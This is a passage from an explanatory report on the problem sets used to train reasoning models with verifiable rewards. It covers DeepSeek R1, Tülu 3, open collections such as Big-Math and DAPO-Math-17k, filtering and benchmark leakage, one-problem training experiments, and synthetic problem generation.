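Neither total fits what DeepSeek reports about R1-Zero. The model trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, for a total of 332,800 questions. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 distinct questions. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger collection than the one in the table, or DeepSeek may have counted passes differently.

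The science questions are mostly chemistry (46.5%) and biology (30.7%), with some physics (15.5%). They are easy to grade but also easy to guess. If the model has to guess on a four-option question, about four of 16 attempts will be right. GRPO would give each of these an advantage of +1.73, the same as if all four had been reached by sound reasoning. The lucky chains of thought have little in common, so much of this noise should cancel out over thousands of questions. But the model may learn to skip the reasoning on hard questions, because a guess without reasoning is rewarded as often as a guess after a failed attempt at reasoning.

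DeepSeek took some of the logic problems from the web and generated others with programs. The web problems are multiple choice. Some of the generated problems turn a programming contest problem and its tests into a reasoning question with a known answer. Others are puzzles, such as ciphers or the game in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Programs can produce these puzzles along with their answers.

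R1 also learned by imitation from a much larger set of problems. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model write several solutions to each of many problems and kept only the correct ones. The resulting data set had 395,285 math examples and 211,129 code examples, but only about 10,000 each for science and logic. This is essentially the STaR method with a much stronger model. For some problems, a fixed program could not check the answer, so DeepSeek had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judge the solution against a reference answer.

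### Tülu 3 and Kimi k1.5

The Allen Institute for AI published *Tulu 3* in November 2024, after o1 and before R1. The paper lists 29,946 training problems. Half were math problems, with 7,473 from GSM8K and 7,500 from MATH. The other 14,973 were ordinary requests with an added condition that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

The institute started from two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that had already been trained on written examples and human preferences. *Tulu 3* reports their scores before and after training on checkable problems.

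| Test | 8 billion, before and after | 70 billion, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3% → 87.6% | 93.5% → 93.5% |
| MATH | 42.0% → 43.7% | 62.3% → 63.0% |
| Following checkable instructions | 81.1% → 82.4% | 82.6% → 83.2% |

These gains are tiny compared with R1-Zero's, although both projects rewarded correct answers. The larger Tülu model had already almost mastered GSM8K, so it could learn little from it. The institute also limited solutions to 2,048 tokens, which left little room for a long chain of thought. The larger model produced 400,000 solutions during training, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million. *Tulu 3* is therefore weak evidence on whether 15,000 math problems are enough, because these other limits could also explain the small gains.

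Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, the same month as R1. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) presents reinforcement learning as an answer to a shortage of data. Training by predicting text can use only the text that exists, whereas a model that explores with rewards produces new training material. The Kimi Team also write that earlier published work of this kind had not produced competitive results, which is a fair description of Tülu 3's math scores.

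### The open collections

NuminaMath was the largest public collection of math problems with solutions. Project Numina released its first version, with about 859,000 problems, in July 2024, two months before o1. It combined Chinese school exams, olympiads, American contests, posts from the Art of Problem Solving forum, GSM8K, MATH and three synthetic sets. Because the solutions were meant for models to imitate, many problems had no separate answer key, and developers had to extract the answer from the box at the end of the solution.

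Several groups then made problem collections specifically for RLVR, mostly in the first half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe how these groups chose and cleaned the problems.

| Collection | Made by | Problems | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | SynthLabs and Stanford University | 251,000 | NuminaMath and two sets of contest problems |
| DeepScaleR | Agentica Project | 40,000 | American contests and two existing sets |
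| DAPO-Math-17k | ByteDance | 17,000 | Art of Problem Solving website |
| DeepMath-103K | Tencent | 103,000 | Two sets of questions from the web |
| Skywork-OR1 | Skywork | 105,000 math, 13,700 code | As DeepScaleR, plus NuminaMath; LeetCode and TACO for code |

### Cleaning a collection

A problem that is useful for training a model by imitation may be useless or harmful as a source of rewards. For *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) kept only problems with a single answer that a program can verify and that a model can't easily guess. They cut 643,374 problems to 463,426 by removing duplicates within each source, problems whose solutions didn't have exactly one boxed answer, and problems that needed a missing figure. They then ran filters over the whole collection and checked samples of the results by hand.

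| Filter | Problems matched | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 117,018 | Guessing often succeeds |
| Several questions in one | 87,984 | No single answer to compare |
| Proofs | 40,509 | No final answer |
| Near-copies | 27,952 | Too much practice on one problem |
| Yes or no | 5,375 | Guessing succeeds half the time |
| True or false | 949 | Guessing succeeds half the time |

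Some problems matched several filters, and together the filters matched 233,907 problems, just over half of those remaining. Most of the multiple-choice questions came from the Chinese school exams, and most of the proofs came from the olympiad problems.

The filter for near-copies compares problems by meaning, so it also catches copies with changed numbers. Albalak and colleagues found that even strict settings sometimes grouped unrelated short problems. They chose a setting that left no copies they could find, even though it also removed some good problems. Using the filter, they found that nearly all of GSM8K and MATH had near-copies elsewhere in the collection.

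Wrong answer keys are harder to find, because checking a key means solving the problem. Albalak and colleagues used two open models to do this. The smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, tried each problem 64 times, and the larger one, with 405 billion parameters, tried it up to eight times. If neither reached the given answer, they dropped the problem. This removes many wrong keys, but also correct problems that were too hard for both models. A wrong key can survive if it matches a common mistake. The method also helps explain why Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 attempts on only 4.0% of the finished set, because most problems it could not solve were already gone, unless the larger model had solved them. They did not apply this test to GSM8K, MATH and the two contest sets, which already had separate answers.

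Tencent's team checked the answer keys of DeepMath-103K by generating three solutions to each problem and keeping only the problems where all three reached the same answer. Independent errors rarely lead to the same answer, though a model can make the same mistake three times. Like the Big-Math method, this favours problems that existing models can solve.

ByteDance changed the questions in DAPO-Math-17k so that every answer is a whole number, which an answer matcher can check with almost no errors. For example, a matcher failed to recognize 448/15625 as equal to 0.028672, but if the question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator instead, the only acceptable answer would be 16,073.

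The choice of checker can matter as much as the answer key. When the company Bespoke Labs filtered worked solutions from R1 for its own data set, it kept 25% of them with a rule-based matcher and 73% after switching to a small OpenAI model as judge. The judge may have accepted some wrong answers, but the matcher probably rejected many correct ones, since it discarded most of a strong model's solutions.

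Many multiple-choice questions are difficult and have reliable answer keys, so Big-Math keeps 47,010 of them, rewritten as open questions. Some only need their options deleted. Others, such as "Which of these numbers is prime?", make no sense without the options and need a new question. Eurus-2-RL-Data, an earlier 2025 collection, also contains rewritten versions of many of NuminaMath's multiple-choice questions, which later collections reused.

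Huang and colleagues found that training on problems rewritten as open questions slightly raised the math scores of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba with 1.7 billion parameters. The model averaged 14.2% on seven hard math tests after training on the original olympiad problems and 14.8% after training on the rewritten ones. When the training problems came from two American contests, rewriting them raised the average from 15.0% to 16.4%.

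### Tracing 1.45 million problems

By 2026 researchers had copied, filtered and merged these collections so often that it was hard to tell where a problem came from. In May of that year, Huang and colleagues at Peking University and Tencent reconstructed the history of these collections. They gathered the main RLVR sets and the older collections they drew on, and put all the questions into one format.

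1. They went through the collections in order of release and computed a short code from the text of each question. Identical questions have identical codes, so the first appearance of a question showed which collection had introduced it.
2. For questions without an exact match, a program found the closest one by meaning, and the researchers decided by hand whether the two were really the same.
3. They looked at the questions still unmatched, guessed from their style which older collection might be missing, added it and started again.

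They stopped when fewer than 1% of the questions were left. The result covers 1,450,827 entries, more than 99.7% of which trace back to 20 original sources.

| Original source | Entries |
|---|---|
| Chinese school exams | 342,217 |
| Olympiads and similar contests | 296,998 |
| Synthetic problems in NuminaMath | 149,520 |
| Orca-Math, synthetic primary-school problems | 125,311 |
| Art of Problem Solving forum | 107,244 |
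| Stack Exchange | 97,025 |
| Older synthetic sets, including MathQA | 86,172 |
| Synthetic contest problems in NuminaMath | 83,407 |
| All others | 162,933 |

The two largest sources account for 44% of the entries, and about 31% come from sources that Huang and colleagues class as synthetic. AddSub, a 2014 set of addition and subtraction word problems, is still in the pool. The researchers could not trace the sources further back, partly because earlier papers and files had disappeared.

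### Leaked test problems

The 36,148 training problems that match benchmark questions entered the collections in several ways. Some collections include entire benchmarks. DeepScaleR, for example, contains Omni-MATH, whose olympiad-level problems other researchers use as a test. In other cases, two people copied the same contest problem from different websites, with different spacing or notation.

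Overlap between training and test problems is hardest to detect when the question has been changed. One olympiad problem describes a game on a row of nine cells that ends with the number 2ⁿ in one cell, and asks for the greatest possible number of moves in terms of n. The answer in Big-Math is a formula, but a benchmark released in November 2025 sets n to 40, so its answer is 200,293,447. Albalak and colleagues had removed test problems from Big-Math by looking for identical text in two benchmarks. Neither that method nor any other filter could have caught this overlap, because the newer benchmark did not exist when they released Big-Math. Anyone who builds a test from old contest problems risks choosing some that are already in training sets.

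Leaked benchmark problems seem to have had little effect in this kind of training. Huang and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model only on benchmark problems that had leaked into training sets, including the test questions from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. It then scored 42.7% on those test questions, compared with 42.8% when it was trained on Orca-Math's synthetic primary-school problems instead. A model that learns by reward sees only whether its own attempt was right, not the answer itself, so it has less to memorize than a model that learns by imitation. However, the run made only about ten passes through the leaked problems, and a longer one might give a different result.

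Removing the leaked problems didn't lower scores either. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 24.4% after training on the original DeepScaleR and 26.1% after training on the cleaned version. Removing them from DAPO-Math-17k changed the average by less than half a point. Huang and colleagues suggest that leaked problems may be noisy or hard to learn from. Some of the tests have very few questions, so differences of this size could also come partly from chance.

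Imitation data may be riskier, because the model learns from the full solution. Zhang and colleagues reviewed reports on imitation sets and found that only two described a proper search for benchmark problems. They also cite a finding that several popular sets contain parts of MATH-500.

### Do larger collections train better models?

Huang and colleagues removed leaked problems from five of the collections and trained the same two Qwen3 base models on each, using GRPO with eight solutions per problem. Their average again excludes MATH-500.

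| Training set | Problems | Average, 1.7 billion parameters | Average, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.8% | 18.6% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 17,000 | 15.0% | 29.3% |
| DeepScaleR | 40,000 | 14.7% | 26.1% |
| DeepMath-103K | 103,000 | 15.4% | 25.1% |
| Skywork-OR1 (math) | 105,000 | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 220,000 | 14.0% | 25.0% |

On the larger model, the smallest set did best by more than three points, and the sets ranked almost in reverse order of size. On the smaller model, the results were much closer, and DAPO-Math-17k came third.

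This is good evidence that the average problem in DAPO-Math-17k was more useful, but weak evidence about the effect of a collection's size. Each run lasted 500 steps of 128 problems, or 64,000 problems. That was enough to use each problem in DAPO-Math-17k nearly four times, but fewer than a third of those in OpenR1-Math-220k. A longer run might have favored the larger collection, both by using more of it and by reaching the point where repeating the smaller one stopped helping.

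The whole-number answers may explain part of DAPO-Math-17k's lead, since the matcher would have made fewer mistakes. They also match the format of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number. Training on DAPO-Math-17k gave 27.9% on the 2024 exam, compared with 23.4% for DeepScaleR and about 17% for each of the others. But the set also did best on OlympiadBench, which has more varied answers, so format does not explain all of its advantage. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, training on DAPO-Math-17k raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 43.6% to 54.0%, while training on DeepScaleR lowered it slightly.

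The researchers also made a version of DAPO-Math-17k, called DAPO++, that replaced the leaked problems with questions from Stack Exchange. They trained a separate model on each of the original sources and chose questions that the model could solve only after this training. The larger model averaged 29.6% when trained on DAPO++, 0.3 points more than when trained on the original, which is too little to show that the selection method works.

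The models trained separately on each source gave a clearer result about difficulty. These runs started from the smaller base model, which had an average score of 15.5%, with MATH-500 included in the average. Training on almost any single source raised the average to between 19.6% and 21.9%, but training on GSM8K alone cut it to 7.6%. Chinese school exams gave 21.2% and olympiad problems 19.6%, so harder problems were not always better for a model this small.

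### How much was new in 2025?

The 2025 collections added little new mathematics. DeepMath-103K contributed the most, with 97,025 entries from Stack Exchange that earlier RLVR sets had not used. Its makers had to rewrite conversational questions so that each asked for one specific answer. Huang and colleagues trace another 32,227 entries to Big-Math's rewritten questions, 14,838 to a collection called AReaL-boba and 5,294 to DAPO-Math-17k. Together these come to about 149,000 entries, or 10% of the total. Even this overstates the new material, because the Big-Math entries are older multiple-choice questions in a new form and the Stack Exchange questions were already years old.

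Code followed a similar pattern. SYNTHETIC-1 reached 144,000 programming problems by drawing on Codeforces and older sets such as APPS, CodeContests and TACO, and by translating Python problems into three other programming languages. DeepCoder selected problems from TACO, SYNTHETIC-1 and a recent benchmark, and dropped any with fewer than five tests. Open-R1's Codeforces set covers more than 10,000 problems going back to the site's first contests. Its main contribution was validated tests, which DeepSeek had also had to rebuild for itself.

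Most of the work in 2025 therefore went into making old problems usable for rewards. The raw material for a math set as large as R1's had been public since at least July 2024. Big-Math kept about 204,000 problems unchanged, mostly from NuminaMath, while DeepSeek's set for R1 had 26,000. Big-Math's filters needed language models to recognize unsuitable questions and test the answer keys, and the larger of the two Llama models that tested the keys had been public only since July 2024.

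## How many checkable problems does reasoning training need?

A single problem can be enough for a small model that has already trained on a lot of mathematical text. In one 2025 experiment, training on one problem raised such a model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, as much as training on 1,209 problems did. But most of that gain came from getting the model to finish its answers, and it remained far weaker than R1. Models that started with less mathematics, or that already wrote long chains of thought, gained more from larger sets.

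### One problem about a sail

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter math model from Alibaba. They trained it for 500 steps on 1,209 problems drawn at random from DeepScaleR, and ranked the problems by how much the model's success rate on each varied during training. They then went back to the original model and trained it on one problem, with 128 copies in every batch. The model wrote eight solutions per copy, or 1,024 per step, for up to 2,000 steps.

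The top-ranked problem is about the wind pressure on a sail, which varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds of pressure on 2 square feet, and the task is to find the speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. If P = kAV³, the first case gives k = 1/256. The second then gives V³ = 2,048, so V is about 12.70.

The answer key lists 12.8, which is slightly wrong, so the checker rewarded that answer and rejected the more accurate 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. Changing the key to 12.7 made little difference to the test scores.

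The best single problem was the thirteenth in the ranking. It gives three points on a circle and asks for the value of m that makes the line mx + y − 1 = 0 cut the circle in a chord of length 4. The answer is 4/3, which the untrained model found in 21.9% of its attempts.

| Training problems | MATH-500 | Average of six math tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Sail problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
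| Circle problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Both | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 from DeepScaleR | 73.6% | 35.9% |
| 7,500 from MATH | At most 75.4% | 36.7% |

Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on these same six tests. This inflates every run's scores, so differences of about a point are weak evidence that one run is better than another.

Of the 14 problems that the team tried individually, 12 raised the MATH-500 score by at least 28 points. The subject of the problem hardly mattered. For example, training on the circle problem raised the score on algebra questions from 37.1% to 89.5%. The other two were a problem with a wrong answer key and one that was too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward on either, but they still raised the MATH-500 score by 18 and 9 points.

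The model was solving its one problem nearly every time before step 100, and a group of eight correct solutions gives GRPO no signal. Still, in the run on the circle problem, the average test score rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours varied output. The bonus made the model occasionally make mistakes, and when one solution in eight is wrong, its advantage is −2.65, which pushes the model strongly away from the mistake. In a run on the sail problem without the bonus, scores improved little after step 150.

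Late in training, the model's solutions to the sail problem turned into gibberish in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in. Its solutions to the test problems stayed readable.

This method needs fewer answer keys but not less computing. A run of 2,000 steps produces about 2 million solutions, nearly two-fifths as many as R1-Zero generated. The team also needed a larger collection to choose its problems from, because it ranked them using a run on all 1,209.

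### One problem about DNA

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, tested whether a single problem could also improve a model in other subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, for 140 steps on a problem that combines biology, chemistry and physics, which a language model wrote to their instructions. The task is to calculate how many photons of violet light it takes to break the 30 hydrogen bonds joining the two strands of a DNA fragment.

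The answer in the key is 2, which several strong models had agreed on. But with the constants given in the problem, the bonds need 9.96 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and two photons supply only 9.94 × 10⁻¹⁹, so strictly the answer should be 3. As with the sail problem, the training still worked with a slightly wrong key.

After this training, the model averaged 30.8% across eight subject areas, compared with 19.5% after training on about 8,000 MATH problems. It averaged 25.0% after training on 1,389 MATH problems that an earlier project, LIMR, had chosen by how the model learned from them, and 24.1% after training on the sail problem.

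GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, has four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. Over three runs, the model averaged 11.9% after training on the MATH problems and 20.3% after training on the DNA problem. Both scores are below chance, probably because the model often failed to give an option letter, so part of the DNA problem's lead may come from answer format. The lead was smaller on the full version of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, where the model scored 37.6% after the DNA problem, 31.7% after the MATH problems and 30.3% before any training.

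The choice of problem also mattered more here than in the sail experiment. After training on one geometry problem from MATH, the model scored 26.6% on MATH-500, while training on most other single problems gave scores of 70% or more.

### LIMO and s1 used worked solutions

Two other projects from early 2025 got large gains from about a thousand problems, but they did so by training a model to imitate written solutions. *LIMO* (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 carefully chosen problems with long solutions. *s1* (2025) trained the same model on 1,000 problems with solutions written by one of Google's reasoning models. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 26.7% to 56.7%.

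These results are weak evidence of how many checkable problems reinforcement learning needs, because both models had long solutions to imitate. The s1 method also needed an existing reasoning model to write the solutions, so it could not have produced the first reasoning model.

### How much of the gain was format

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B put an answer in a box for only 60% of the MATH-500 problems. About 40% of its solutions ended in repetition, often without reaching an answer. To see how much this explained, Wang and colleagues ran the training again with a reward for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong.

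| Training on the sail problem | MATH-500 | Average of six math tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Reward for a readable answer | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Reward for the correct answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |

Rewarding readable answers produced about 80% of the gain on MATH-500 and two-thirds of the gain in the average score. This reward gave almost the same results with 1,209 problems, so answer format also accounts for much of the apparent learning from the larger set.

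A second language model looked for the correct answer anywhere in the solutions and found it in 35.8% of them, about the same as the ordinary score, so the original model was not simply leaving correct answers outside the box. Training got the model to continue its solutions until they reached an answer, and many of those answers were right.

A worked example in the prompt had a similar effect. The untrained model scored 59.0% on MATH-500 when each question followed the sail problem and the model's own solution to it. With the same method, a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after training on the sail problem.

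Training with only the entropy bonus, and no reward for answers, raised the small model's MATH-500 score to 63.4% within 20 steps. With further training, the output soon became random and the score fell to zero as a result. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early gain also came from format. That gain probably explains why the two problems that almost never earned a reward still helped.

Alibaba also publishes a version of the small model that it has trained to answer questions. This version scored 73.4% on MATH-500 and 35.6% on average before Wang and colleagues trained it. Training on one problem had thus improved the base model about as much as Alibaba's further training had. Training Alibaba's version on the sail problem raised its average to 37.1%, and training it on the 1,209 problems instead raised it to 38.2%.

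Better formatting does not explain all of the improvement. When the team reduced the sail problem to its last step, the cube root of 2,048, the average reached only 30.0%, barely higher than with the reward for readable answers. The full problem also requires setting up a formula and finding a constant, and those steps seem to have taught the model something more.

### Random rewards and memorized tests

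*Spurious Rewards* (2025), a study led from the University of Washington, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. The model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, versus 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, generally gained nothing from random and other spurious rewards.

The study attributes the gain from random rewards to GRPO's limit on each update, which makes those rewards reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. Without the limit, they should push the model towards and away from any habit about equally often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to reason by writing short programs without running them, and its solutions with programs were more often right than those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with programs from 65% to over 90%.

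Random errors in the answer key do limited harm to these models, as in the earlier experiment that reversed 40% of the rewards. When Wang and colleagues gave 60% of the 1,209 problems wrong answer keys, the small model's average fell only from 35.9% to 34.6%. With 90% wrong, its average fell to 31.2%, below the result for the sail problem alone. A consistent error did more damage. When they changed the sail problem's key to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, the model learned to answer 4 and scored only 57.0% on MATH-500. With a key so far off that the model never matched it, the model scored 64.4%.

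The Qwen2.5 models may also have been trained on the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. When given questions published after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model completed none. The same study generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have been trained on, and only correct rewards steadily improved performance on these.

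Memorization could inflate the one-problem results, because a model that learns to finish its answers can then produce answers it has already seen. The 2025 Invitational is a rough check because it took place after Qwen2.5's release. Training on the sail problem raised the small model's score there from 4.6% to 7.1%, and training on the 1,209 problems raised it to 8.3%. These gains are far smaller than on MATH-500. Memorization is one possible reason, but the exam is also much harder and has only 30 questions.

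### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning may not need many problems if it mostly makes a model use abilities it already has. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer Alibaba model, with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17k, after removing problems that also appeared in their tests. On 120 problems from the 2022 to 2025 Invitationals, the model's share of correct attempts rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

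They then let the untrained model write the solutions with occasional help from the trained one:

1. At each token, both models computed the next token they considered most probable.
2. If the two agreed, the untrained model picked the next token in its usual, partly random way.
3. If they disagreed, the solution continued with the trained model's token.

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. The solutions also became almost twice as long, because each token from the trained model influenced everything after it. Starting every solution with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

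The other changes were harder to imitate. Most of the tokens the trained model supplied were ordinary words, and only 2.6% of those examined were "Wait" or similar openings. When the researchers inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, the score fell to 4.5%, less than half the untrained model's. Training had apparently taught the model when to stop and check, which a fixed rule does not capture.

Given 256 tries per problem, the untrained model caught up with the trained one, solving 61.6% of the problems at least once compared with 61.4%. DeepSeek had seen a similar pattern with its 2024 math model. Some of these successes were probably luck, because answers on this exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A combination of the two models solved 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trained model's choices are more useful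 than its own results after many attempts suggest, but they don't claim that training created new abilities.

This supports the idea that a small signal can bring out a lot of ability a model already has. But the trained model in this study had practised on thousands of problems, so the experiment does not show that one problem would have taught it to make the same choices.

### Where more problems helped

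Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on other models. The table gives averages over the same six tests.

| Starting model | Before | Sail problem | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | – | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 47.9% | 49.1% |

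Qwen2.5-1.5B is a general model without the extra mathematical training, and training on one problem gave it about two-thirds of the gain that training on 1,209 did. The last model in the table had already learned to imitate R1's long chains of thought. It got worse after about 100 steps of training on the sail problem alone, but kept improving for longer with 4 or 16 problems. In all three cases where the team tried 16 problems, the results came close to those from the full set.

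The harder math tests have so few questions that differences between training sets are difficult to measure. On MATH-500, however, the larger set led to higher scores for every model Li and colleagues tried, including the four below.

| Starting model | Before | DNA problem | About 8,000 MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.6% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6% | 76.0% | 77.6% |
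| Qwen3-8B | 58.8% | 73.2% | 79.8% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% | 73.0% |

Training on the DNA problem alone failed on OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model that had trained on extra mathematical text, so such text does not guarantee that one problem will be enough. The model could learn from rewards, since it gained more than 60 points from training on the MATH problems. Something in the larger set, perhaps its variety or its many easier problems, helped the model begin to improve when the DNA problem did not. On the Qwen models, training on the DNA problem gave better results than training on the MATH problems on most of the science tests.

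*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) compared larger sets in longer training runs. Models trained only on the MATH problems stopped improving, while models trained on a more varied collection of 57,000 problems kept improving on both the training problems and the tests. This fits the fact that problems a model has mastered no longer give it a training signal. The runs in the earlier comparison of open collections were too short to show this effect.

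Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) trained the same R1-imitating model of 1.5 billion parameters on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and following instructions. Its score on the 2024 Invitational rose from about 29% to 48%. The paper also reports that the trained model solved some problems that the original model failed even after many attempts, which contradicts the view that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities. But the run was also long and used an adjusted training method, so the result does not show how much the larger number of problems helped.

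In both studies, every model trained on one problem scored 28% or less on the 2024 Invitational, while R1-Zero scored 77.9%. R1-Zero was far larger and could write much longer solutions, while most of Wang and colleagues' models had to stop at 3,072 tokens. Wang and colleagues' largest model had 7 billion parameters and Li and colleagues' largest had 14 billion, so neither study shows how well a model of R1's size would score after training on one problem.

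## Can models write their own training problems?

Models can write new problems in almost unlimited numbers, but a new problem is useful for RLVR only if the checker has the right answer to it. A model that invents a question usually has to solve it as well, so any mistakes it makes end up in the answer key. The main methods differ in how they get a reliable answer. In published accounts of strong models, synthetic problems have so far supplemented human-written ones rather than replaced them.

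### Altering problems with known answers

The simplest method starts from a problem that already has an answer key. In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6. A model can reword the story without changing the answer. It can also remove one of the numbers, supply the original answer, and ask how many batches of two dozen Beth baked if each of the 16 people got 6 cookies. The answer must be 4, the number the model removed, so nobody has to solve the new problem.

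MetaMath, a data set from 2023, was built by applying both methods to GSM8K and MATH, and its makers trained models to imitate the results. *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reports that a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters solved 14.6% of GSM8K without training on MetaMath and 66.5% with it.

Liu and colleagues built their own data set without known answers. They showed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 one GSM8K training question at a time and asked for ten similar ones, each with a Python program that works out the answer. This produced 12.3 million problems for about $3,600. They removed programs that did not run, but could not check whether the others were right. GPT-3.5 solved 77.4% of the GSM8K test, so if it did about as well on its own questions, more than a fifth of the answers were wrong.

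Imitation worked despite these errors. A model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 44.6% to 68.2% on GSM8K after training on the synthetic problems. The last third of the problems added little, perhaps because all 12.3 million were variations on about 7,500 questions.

### Joining solved problems

Rewording a problem does not make it much harder, and in RLVR a model learns nothing from problems it always solves. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes harder problems by joining two solved ones, as in this example.

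1. The first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The values are 5 and 2, so the answer is 7. The new problem calls this sum X.
2. The second problem asks for a simpler form of 2((5p + 1) − 2p · 4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6p − 9). The new problem replaces the first 1 with Y.
3. Because 7 − 1 = 6, the new problem adds that Y is 6 less than X.

The joined problem has the same answer as the second one, 16p − 31. If a solver finds only n = 5, Y becomes −1 and the final answer becomes 16p − 35, so the answer matcher also catches a mistake in the first half. A language model does the rewriting and checks that the joined problem makes sense.

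The team measured how quickly ordinary problems stop being useful for training. When it trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 MATH problems, the share that the model solved on all eight attempts passed 50% within 50 steps and settled at about 75%. That left roughly 3,000 useful problems. Joining problems together makes some of the others useful again. If a model solves each of two independent problems 90% of the time, it solves the pair 81% of the time, and the chance that all eight attempts succeed falls from 43% to 19%.

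The table gives average scores on four hard math tests after training with GRPO.

| Starting model | 12,000 MATH problems | 12,000 joined problems | 199,000 joined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 18.8% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.1% | 21.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.7% | 30.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.5% | 30.1% | 29.8% |

The gains for the three smaller models are modest and consistent. The much larger gain in the last row is less reliable. After ordinary training, that 30-billion-parameter model scored below the smallest one, so the ordinary run probably went badly. The 4-billion-parameter model did best, at 26.3%, when it trained on single problems, then pairs, then chains of three. It scored only 8.6% after training on 12,000 MetaMath problems, half its score with the plain MATH problems, although MetaMath had worked well for imitation.

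Joining three contest problems into a chain makes a longer problem with more room for mistakes, but solving it takes no ideas beyond those needed for the original three.

### Taking the answer that most solutions share

For a problem without an answer key, researchers often have a model solve it many times and take the most common answer as correct. Nvidia did this on a large scale for the 2025 AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, a competition for open models. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) collected 540,000 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum.

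| Type of problem | Number | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question with an answer in the forum discussion | 190,000 | Forum users |
| Question with no answer that a model could extract | 90,000 | Most common answer among the solutions |
| Proof that a model had turned into a question with an answer | 260,000 | Most common answer among the solutions |

About 65% of the answers thus came from models, although people had written the problems or the proofs behind them. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem. The team kept 3.2 million solutions that matched the chosen answers and trained models to imitate them. An early version of its 14-billion-parameter model won the competition by solving 34 of 50 unpublished problems.

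The most common answer among a model's solutions can be wrong. Suppose a model finds the right answer to a problem in 20% of its attempts and makes the same tempting mistake in 40%. Among 32 solutions, the mistake will appear about 13 times and the right answer about six times, so the mistake becomes the answer key. As in the one-problem experiments, this does more harm than a random error in the key, because the model already tends to make the mistake and is now rewarded for it.

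Discarding problems whose solutions disagree makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it also removes the hard problems. Liu and colleagues rejected this filter for that reason. An early version of their 350-million-parameter model solved about half of the GSM8K test but over 87% of the synthetic questions on which GPT-3.5's answers agreed.

Agreement works better when a stronger model labels problems for a weaker one, since problems that are hard for the student may be easy for the teacher. Nvidia did this with R1 as the teacher. A company training the strongest model available has no such teacher. Even strong teachers can agree on a wrong answer, as they did on the DNA problem.

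### Trying to prove the answer wrong

Another reply to the objection is to test an answer in ways that do not depend on repeating the same solution. In June 2026, Li, Zheng and colleagues tried this in *VeriEvol* on math problems with images, such as charts and geometric figures. They started with easy questions about existing images and had a model rewrite each one to require more reasoning. A filter rejected new questions that a model could answer without the image.

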